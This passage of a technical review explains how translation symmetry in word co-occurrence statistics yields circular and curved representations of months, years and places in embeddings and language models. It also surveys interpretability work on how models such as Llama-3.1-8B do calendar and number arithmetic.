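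Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three to a data symmetry they call translation symmetry. As in the earlier example, how often the names of two months occur near each other in Wikipedia depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between the months. Their proofs concern word embeddings, which are much simpler than transformers. They then check whether transformers show the same shapes.

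### From word counts to a circle

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word is in. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often words occur near each other. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j together within a window of 16 words. If words were scattered independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

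M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

which is 0 for independent words and always lies between −2 and 2. For two words that occur together three times as often as chance, M is 1. It stays close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which would be 1.1 here.

Karkada and others showed earlier that word2vec approximately factorises this matrix, meaning it learns vectors whose dot products are as close as possible to the entries of M. The best vectors use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the shape the months form depends only on the 12 × 12 block of M for the months.

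Translation symmetry means that M_ij = C(distance between i and j) for some function C. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, or as December and January. Each row of the block is the row above shifted by one place, so the block is a circulant matrix. It is a weighted sum of the cyclic shift matrices from the analysis of modular addition, so its eigenvectors are the same waves, and the eigenvalue of each wave is a Fourier coefficient of C. The sine and cosine of frequency k share an eigenvalue because C has the same value for forward and backward intervals. Month number m therefore gets a pair of coordinates proportional to cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12). For k = 1, these coordinates put the months on a circle in calendar order.

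### Four seasons

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the names of the seasons. Suppose M has these entries:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine wave with a period of one year, gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0). Winter's entry is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and spring's is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 0.9, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.3. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.9, but it adds the same number to all four words, so subtracting the average removes it.

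Scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embedding:

| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle. The third coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this saddle in language models' activations for the months, and they call it a Pringle after the potato crisp.

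Whether the circle is the most prominent feature depends on the statistics of the text as well as its symmetry. If writers mostly contrasted winter with summer, so that the matrix entries were 0.4 for opposite seasons and 0.1 for neighbours, the matrix would still be circulant and have the same waves. But the fast wave would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circle only 0.6, so the main direction would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that C falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, which always gives the slow waves the largest eigenvalues.

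### Years and maps

Years do not wrap around, so the first and last years of the range have neighbours on only one side. The matrix is therefore no longer circulant, even though the statistics can still depend only on the interval between two years. Karkada and colleagues also solve this case for an exponential C. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but the range no longer has to contain a whole number of waves.

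Suppose that C shrinks by a factor of e over half the range. The formulas then give the first three components about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 waves, with amplitudes of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28. The first component rises through most of the range, while the second peaks in the middle and is low at both ends, so plotting them against each other produces an open arch. The third and later components oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes, producing the ripples that researchers see when they view the curve in more than two dimensions.

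This also explains why a linear probe can read off the year. The probe adds waves together to approximate a straight line. A few slow waves give a rough approximation, and each faster one improves it. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probe's squared error. When the probe uses the top r components, the bound is proportional to 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for places. The proof assumes evenly spaced words and a range that wraps around, but the error on the training years in Wikipedia embeddings fell at about the predicted rate.

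### Comparing the curves with real models

Karkada and colleagues used 2.72 billion words of text to compute embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. They estimated the exponential's free parameters from the same text and drew the predicted curves. The embeddings of the months and of the years from 1700 to 2020 closely followed these curves. When they treated every date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

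The researchers found similar shapes for months and years in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. For the 48 contiguous US states, they compared word embeddings, Gemma, and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The states are unevenly spaced, so they calculated the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix in which the association between states decreases with distance. In all three models, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as the calculated eigenvectors did.

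The theory gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right, but usually not their absolute size. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, when in Wikipedia about half of them are negative. Gemma also had structure that the theory lacks. It processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735 and 1835 were similar. Its strongest component for the states, which the researchers left out, mostly separated one-token names from two-token names.

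Most of these comparisons are visual. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for the months of the year on a much smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words and measured the fit. They used the cosine between each month's predicted and actual vectors over the first four components, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months' names were shuffled.

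### Removing what should produce the circle

The months still form a circle in the right order after the data on how often they occur together is deleted. Karkada and colleagues describe this test as removing all sentences that mention two months, but they instead set every entry of the matrix M between two months to 0, as if the months occurred independently. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between the months' vectors were close to the deleted values.

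The information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word i has a time of year t_i when it is most common, and that its probability at time t is P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g has its peak at zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j · (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

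for some function K. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of a shared hidden variable, the time of year, and it extends to every seasonal word.

An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words cannot reproduce every entry, so it keeps the patterns that many words share. In the season example, we can add one helper word for each season, with the same statistics as the season's name, and then set the 16 entries between the names to 0. The two strongest directions (leaving aside the constant one) still place the names on a circle, but its radius falls from 0.67 to 0.45. With ten helpers for each season, the radius is 0.62. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the effect of changing the 144 entries between the months shrinks to zero as the number of seasonal words grows.

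They also tested which words matter. The twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle without any month–month entries. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, gave no clear order. A common seasonal cause is therefore a convincing explanation for the circle in word embeddings. None of this work retrained a transformer on edited text, so it is unknown whether a transformer's circle would survive in the same way.

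### Word analogies

The best-known geometric pattern in word embeddings, the linear analogy, was known before the circles. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derived such analogies from co-occurrence statistics, mainly for embeddings that reproduce those statistics exactly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the analogies also hold in embeddings with few dimensions.

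Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio P_ij/(P_i P_j) is then a product with one factor per attribute. Suppose the factor for royalty is 1.6 if two words agree and 0.4 if they differ, and the factor for gender is likewise 1.2 or 0.8. The ratio is then 1.6 · 0.8 = 1.28 for "king" and "queen", and 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32 for "king" and "woman".

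Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each attribute then contributes one coordinate to the embedding. If we leave out a constant that all words share, these numbers put "king" at (0.83, −0.45), "queen" at (0.83, 0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45). The four words are the corners of a rectangle, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

The operations that switch attributes on and off also form an abelian group, the one behind XOR, and its characters are the eigenvectors when both values of every attribute are equally common. But this symmetry does not explain the analogies, because it would also allow a coordinate for the product of two attributes, equal to 1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". On that coordinate, king − man + woman gives −3, while "queen" has 1. The analogies come from the product structure, because independence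 removes such coordinates from the PMI. Korchinski and colleagues show that the analogies hold exactly even when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, which breaks the symmetry.

On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings built from Wikipedia's statistics did better with the logarithm than with the raw ratio, as the model predicts. Accuracy dropped very little when the researchers deleted the statistics for pairs that exemplify an analogy, such as king–queen and man–woman. As with the months, this is because the deleted entries are few and many other words carry the attribute. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies real words. For example, some words have several meanings, and some attributes form hierarchies.

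### How symmetric text really is

Translation symmetry is never exact in real text. After Storan and colleagues separated the month of May from the verb "may" in their corpus, the average of M over all pairs of months with the same interval predicted the individual entries with an R² of 0.87. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the main directions for word embeddings, because its other meaning displaces it from the circle. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years do not fit the pattern of the others.

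Storan and colleagues also extend the theory beyond shifts. Suppose a group acts on a set of words so that exactly one group element takes a chosen starting word to each word in the set. If this action leaves the statistics unchanged, the coordinates of the embedding are entries of the group's irreps. Their non-abelian example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a chord shifts all its notes by the same amount, and inverting it switches it between major and minor. These operations form the symmetry group of a regular 12-sided polygon. A model invariant under the whole group explained 82.2% of the variance in the chord statistics with 19 free parameters, while a model invariant only under transposition explained 83.0% with 26.

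In the main plane of the chord embedding, neighbouring major chords are a fifth apart, forming the circle of fifths from music theory. This arrangement corresponds to frequency 5. The months' pattern, with frequency 1, would instead make chords a semitone apart neighbours. As with the seasons, the symmetry allows both, and Bach's habits determine which one appears. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Storan and colleagues computed the embedding from the same matrix whose symmetry they had just measured, so the real test of the premise is the 82.2% figure.

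Whether a symmetry exists can also depend on the kind of text. In five of seven language models, the activations for stars and constellations followed the patterns that Storan and colleagues predict for statistics that depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky. They looked for such statistics in 24 astronomy books and used the four in which co-occurrence was significantly related to position. The Wikipedia corpus, 130 times as large as those four books, showed no such relation. The four books show that some text has the required statistics, but because they were selected for this relation, they are weak evidence that the models learned their map of the sky from such text.

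Numbers are harder to explain than years. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) cites several studies in which language models represent numbers with waves of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These waves are compatible with translation symmetry, because numbers might occur together more often when they differ by a multiple of ten. But the explanation for years does not carry over, because an exponential decline with distance would not produce these waves. They may also have sources other than text statistics. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained only on addition, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether Fourier features appear.

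Storan and colleagues concede that many families of words will have no such symmetry. Researchers chose months, chords and stars because each has a natural geometry. No one knows how much of a vocabulary has this symmetry.

### From word embeddings to transformers

None of these theorems covers a transformer, which learns to predict the next token and changes its activations for a word according to the context. In Gemma, May stayed off the circle in every layer when the prompt was just the name of a month, but moved towards the circle from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can explain why May is off the circle, but not why context moves it closer.

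Other evidence suggests that word statistics still shape much of what a transformer learns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that a two-layer transformer represented the months in a circle. However, the transformer was trained to output which words had appeared so far, which is closer to counting co-occurrences than next-token prediction is.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well fixed word vectors do on tasks that researchers had used to argue that language models contain a model of the world. Probes on averaged word vectors predicted the coordinates of about 40,000 places with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, and the years historical figures died with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57. Probes on the language model Llama-2 did much better, with R² as high as 0.91. Most of that advantage came from putting places in the right country and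 people in the right century. Within a country or a century, all the methods ordered items poorly.

These results support the claim that coordinates can come from word statistics, but they fit less well with a smooth map on which only distance matters. Two towns in the same country share a language and institutions, so they probably share more vocabulary than two towns the same distance apart on opposite sides of a border. A probe can score well by using such groups, even if there is no translation symmetry within them.

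The theory predicts only where the words lie. Researchers draw the curves between them, and these are easy to over-interpret. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the curve for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, compared with 51.4° under perfect seven-day symmetry. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of natural text ending in a day of the week, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them. Adding a clock time moved a day in the expected direction, such as late Monday towards Tuesday, but by at most 6.3°, too little to fill the gaps. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

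## Whether language models calculate with their circles

The statistics of text can explain why the months lie on a circle, but they don't show whether a language model uses that circle to count months. If asked which month is six months after August, a model might rotate August's point halfway around the circle. It might also convert August to 8 and add 6, or recall the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

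### Moving a day around the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then clustered similar directions and looked at what each cluster encoded. In GPT-2, the clearest results were circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found the days and months again but no other clear cases among roughly 2,000 clusters. They call these features irreducible because their two coordinates don't separate into independent features, or into features that never occur together. This statistical property differs from the irreducibility of a group representation.

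The models were next tested on calendar questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 questions about days and 143 of the 144 about months. Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by changing the activation at the name of the day. They moved it to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The intervention worked nearly as well in the plane that the autoencoder had found without using these questions. When they also varied the distance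 from the center, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks.

They also looked for a circle of answers, but none was visible in Mistral's leading components at the end of the question. After they subtracted everything that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could explain, a clear circle of answers appeared in layer 25. This suggested to them that the model might be using a trigonometric algorithm like the Clock or the Pizza.

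The interventions are good evidence that the models read the day in a question off the circle, but they don't show that the models rotate the circle to calculate the answer. A model that read the day off the circle, turned it into a number and never used the circle again would respond in the same way. The circle of answers is also ambiguous evidence, because a model about to write the name of a day probably has that name's usual activations in its late layers, however it chose the day.

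Some of the models' mistakes fit badly with the idea that they calculate by rotation. Going seven days forward is a full turn back to the same day, so it should be the easiest rotation. Mistral got all seven of these questions wrong. For example, it answered that seven days from Monday is Sunday. But the evidence is mixed, because Mistral correctly answered 11 of the 12 questions about going twelve months forward.

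Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model uses the positions between days on the ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at the day's name up to halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the ring, in a direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day outside the ring.

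They also moved the layer 2 activation around the ring at a constant speed and measured the effect in later layers. The effect came in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. These results count against the idea that the model treats the week as continuous, but they don't rule out a Clock, which needs only seven points.

### Adding ordinary numbers

An ordinary sum such as 36 + 47 doesn't wrap around, so it is less obvious why a model would use circles for it. But in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relied on waves in its activations for numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models that had not been fine-tuned on addition (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B). On sums of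 two numbers from 0 to 99, these models were right 77% to 98% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activations after the first layer. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Among the numbers below 100, the strongest component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore described the activation for a number *a* with the terms

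a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which makes nine terms in all. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so the data alone did not settle that choice.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The nine leading components of the real activation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not by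 itself explain the helix's result.

The helix carried less of the useful information than the leading components did on three other tasks: multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division by 5, and solving x − a = 0. The model's representation of numbers therefore probably has further structure that these waves don't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and the MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into logits. At some layers, replacing the activation at the last token with the nine terms for the sum worked better than replacing it with its 27 leading components. The model could still answer 80% of the questions when all but 1% of the neurons were fixed at their average values.

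Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock, but their evidence does not fully support that name. They say that they could not isolate the Clock's central step, which multiplies waves in a by waves in b. The helix they found for the sum shows the form in which GPT-J stores its result, but a different method could produce a result in the same form. A similar doubt applied to the product matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found in networks trained on permutations.

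*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. In the paper's account, many neurons each apply a narrow rule of thumb, and the combination of these rules, called a bag of heuristics, produces the answer. For example, the paper labels one neuron in layer 30 with two rules, one for results that match a pattern of digits and one for results from 4 to 6.

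These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 implements a rule of thumb, and its activation also repeats with a period of ten. Testing whether a number falls within a range requires something like the straight line or a slow wave. The accounts differ mainly on whether the rules act separately on the final answer or first build a common intermediate result. GPT-J's MLPs in layers 14 to 18 affected the answer mostly through later layers, which is evidence for an intermediate result in that model. Llama fitted this account less well in the same study, because the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour than it did for the other two models.

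### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, is the most direct test of what a model does with a calendar question. It compares how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, days of the week and hours of the day with how it adds numbers. They found that in a question about months, for example, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February.

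On a circle, moving from November to March is the same four-month rotation as moving from January to May. But the model correctly answered every question about months that stayed within the calendar year, and only 55% of those that ran past December. These questions went up to 24 months ahead. Questions about hours showed the same pattern, at 100% and 61%. This suggests that the model treats January as the start of a sequence, which a pure rotation would not do.

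To find where the addition happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns which small part of the activations holds a given piece of information. For example, if a part holds the starting month, then patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts its choice of directions in the activations to make such swaps succeed as often as possible. The researchers also searched for the parts that hold the number of months to add and the answer.

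Just before the layer 18 MLP, at the last token of the question, swapping the starting point or the number to add succeeded in 93% to 99% of test cases on the three calendar tasks. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while the answer could now be swapped as a unit. This MLP therefore combines the two inputs. The answer to an ordinary sum became available at the same point.

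Feucht and colleagues then used the method of Engels and colleagues to look for the circle. They found it at the name of the month or day in many layers. At the last token, where the answer forms, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. The information for the answer is already present in layer 18, so the circle appears too late to have produced the answer. The circle that Engels and colleagues found in layer 25 of Mistral may have a similar origin, although nobody has repeated the whole experiment on that model.

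### Swapping sums and months

A missing circle could just mean that the researchers looked for it in the wrong way, so patching between tasks gives stronger evidence. If the model represents "six months after August" as 14 at this stage, its activations should be interchangeable with those for 6 + 8.

In the first direction, the researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the part that held the sum into a question about months. The model should then answer February, the month 14 wraps around to, whatever the question was. At layer 18, patching produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each calendar task. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without patching. The later layers converted the patched sum, since the model did not simply answer "14" to a question about months.

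Patching in the opposite direction distinguishes the two explanations better. The researchers moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt. If the model had computed 8 + 6 with ordinary addition, it should then have produced 14. If it had worked modulo 12, the difference between 14 and 2 would already have been lost.

The difference is visible in the waves. The table compares 14 with three other numbers on circles of various periods. A value of 1 means that both numbers share a point, and −1 means that they lie on opposite sides of the circle.

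| Compared with 14 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

A model with only a twelve-month circle would confuse 14 with 2. A model with decimal waves would tell those apart but might confuse 14 with 114. Longer periods such as 20, 50 and 100 would not help, because they all divide 100.

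In more than 60% of cases, the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have September as their answer, but after patching they led to different numbers. Patching never made the model more likely to name a month. The extra 100 puzzled Feucht and colleagues, who suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit in calendar questions. The table is consistent with this, since decimal waves alone can't determine that digit.

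The model often gets long intervals wrong, such as "twenty months after October." When the researchers patched its activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The results for weekdays were harder to interpret. The same patching gave consistent results only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1. In another experiment, the results made most sense if Saturday counted as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, and convention doesn't help because people disagree about which day starts the week.

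### Twenty-eight neurons

A few neurons do most of the work in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in its MLP whose output lay largely in the part of the activations that holds the sum. They chose the cut-off by eye and were left with 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. The ones that mattered for calendar questions were almost all among those 28. The researchers then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP:

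| Task | Accuracy, intact | 28 neurons off | All but the 28 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Days | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

(The calendar rows cover intervals of up to one full cycle.) Switching the neurons off also reduced accuracy on other wordings of the questions.

The neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes mainly to the plane of its own period, and its neurons' contributions add up to an arrow whose direction gives the sum modulo that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, which is the correct remainder when 22 is divided by either number.

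Llama's MLPs make multiplication easier because each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two results. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depended mainly on the starting point and the other on the number to add. In one period-5 neuron, one factor was active when the starting hour was a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of five. When both conditions hold, the sum is one more than a multiple of five.

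That neuron can be read as one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, but together with the other neurons of its period, it also forms part of a wave in the sum. The product of two periodic factors is the kind of term that appears in the angle-addition identities, so this comes closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. It doesn't show that the neurons carry out the identities exactly.

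The short periods separate neighbouring answers such as 14 and 15, much as additional frequencies do in the small networks trained on modular addition. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only these two made the model put more probability on the answers next to the correct one.

### How far the calendar result reaches

Evidence for the waves themselves is weaker than the evidence for the shared sum. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the waves from ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the model's activations on the calendar tasks and push it towards a chosen sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. This steering worked on average, but only when they made the waves ten times their natural size. It failed on most targets for "three months after January" but succeeded on most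 for "seven months after January". The researchers infer that the waves in layer 18 may not be able to override the rest of the computation by themselves.

All the experiments used one model and asked it only to count forwards. Counting backwards, or finding the distance between two months, might work differently, and Llama's specially suited MLPs could also matter. Within these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with rotation, because the evidence from swapping, errors and shared neurons all points to ordinary addition.

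Addition outside the circle need not contradict the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle at the name of the day, before the addition. The model could use a month's position on its circle to find the month's number, then do the arithmetic in other directions. The circle would then take part in the computation as an input code.

### Counting characters along a curve

Other models do seem to compute with the geometry of a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

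Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. A family of features covers the curve, each active on one stretch of it. The researchers compare these features to place cells, nerve cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far the text is from the edge of the line.

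A made-up example shows why twisting is useful. The counts lie on an arc, one degree apart, so a line with 50 characters is at 50° and a full line of 60 is at 60°. An attention head's score is the cosine of the angle between the running count and the full line, so without a twist the score is highest when the line is full. If the head first twists the running count by 10°, the score is highest when 10 characters remain. Several heads with different twists could together estimate the remaining space fairly precisely.

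To decide whether to start a new line of text, the model arranges its estimates of the space left and the length of the next word at right angles to each other. With one estimate on each axis, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so a network can easily distinguish them.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and they liken these to visual illusions. This kind of test is valuable because it covers the model's behaviour on unusual input as well as the shape of its activations.

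In the made-up example, turning the arc by 10° adds 10 to the count, so rotations represent addition as RoPE's rotations represent distance. The similarity to group theory is only partial, because line lengths don't wrap around and the task involves no finite group. Still, the model can shift a count by transforming the space it lies in, which Llama does not appear to do with its circle of months. One possible reason is that Llama could reuse its existing way of adding numbers for the calendar, whereas the text contains no word or number that gives a running count of characters.

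### The periods come from the notation

Waves appear both in small networks that add modulo 113 and in language models that add months, but the choice of waves has different causes in the two cases. For a prime modulus, nothing in the task favors one frequency over another, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves addition and can turn any frequency into any other. This is consistent with trained networks learning different frequencies from run to run.

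Decimal notation removes that freedom. The periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama's layer 18 all divide 100, so their waves are characters of the integers modulo 100. Group theory describes these features correctly once we know that the numbers are written in base 10. The group for the months, the integers modulo 12, has waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2, and only the period of 2 is among those that Feucht and colleagues found. A researcher who had started from that group's irreps would mostly have searched for the wrong periods.

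The model must still account for the cycle of twelve somewhere, because it turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how. Accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger ones. If the model used a wave of period 12, it would convert 2, 14 and 26 equally easily. The decline looks more like a set of associations that the model has learned well for small numbers and poorly for large ones.

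## Whether networks learn a symmetry as a general rule

A network can respect a symmetry on familiar cases without having a rule that covers new ones, as Llama's errors with larger month sums suggest. Testing it on the unseen part of a group's multiplication table is only a weak check for such a rule. A network trained on half of an addition table may not have seen the pair 5 and 4, but it has seen both numbers in many other pairs. Stricter tests withhold one orientation of an object, every example that contains a particular element, or the meaning of the symbols.

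### Digits with a missing pose

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2025) studied problems where the training data include some classes under every transformation in a group and others under only some. They compare this to a child who has turned toys over in every direction but seen heavy furniture from only a few sides.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every image rotated in equal steps around the full circle. One digit, say 5, never appeared upright in training, while the other nine appeared at every angle. If a network had learned that rotating an image doesn't change which digit it shows, it should recognise an upright 5.

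The experiment used an MLP, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters all over an image) and a vision transformer (which treats patches of an image as tokens). With eight angles, all three were about as accurate on new images in familiar poses as on their training images, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, so there was no grokking. Using more angles, with smaller steps between them, gradually raised accuracy until the networks got the missing pose right. By then the training images included 5s that were almost upright, so a network could succeed by relying on their similarity to the missing pose.

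### Why a fixed measure of similarity fails

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, with the usual scaling of the initial weights, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the network's architecture determines it before training starts. The prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images.

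Take two digits, labelled +1 and −1, each in N rotations. List the 2N images so that the two digits alternate, and suppose the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are in this list, which wraps around. The similarity matrix is then circulant, like the matrix for the months, and its eigenvectors are waves. If one image is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

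error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ)

where the average runs over all 2N eigenvalues. λ_N belongs to the fastest wave, which alternates between +1 and −1 just as the labels do.

A small case shows when this error is low. Let each digit have two poses, upright and upside down. Every image has similarity 1 to itself, c to the other pose of the same digit, and b to both images of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2b + c, 1 − c (twice), and 1 − 2b + c for the fastest wave. If the missing image has the label +1, the predictions are:

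| Similarity to the other digit (b) | Similarity to the same digit's other pose (c) | Error | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The classification is correct when the predicted label is positive, which means the error is below 1. Perin and Deny identify two conditions for success. The classes should be distinct (low b), and the poses of one digit should resemble each other (high c), which happens when the training data sample the rotations densely. The other digit is present in both poses in every row, but its images count only as examples of the wrong class. The calculation does not compare how the two digits change when they rotate.

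Real digits don't alternate so regularly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities along the matrix's diagonals to make it circulant, a step they admit they can't justify in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits and roughly matched the behavior of ordinary trained MLPs.

Convolutional networks can avoid the problem for shifts of the image. If the last layer averages each filter's output over the whole image, shifting the image (with wrap-around at the edges) changes nothing. In the small case, c = 1, so two eigenvalues are 0, the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error is zero. These networks also had surprisingly small errors on rotated digits, although their design does not include rotations. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this, but suspect that the network detects local details that the rotated images share.

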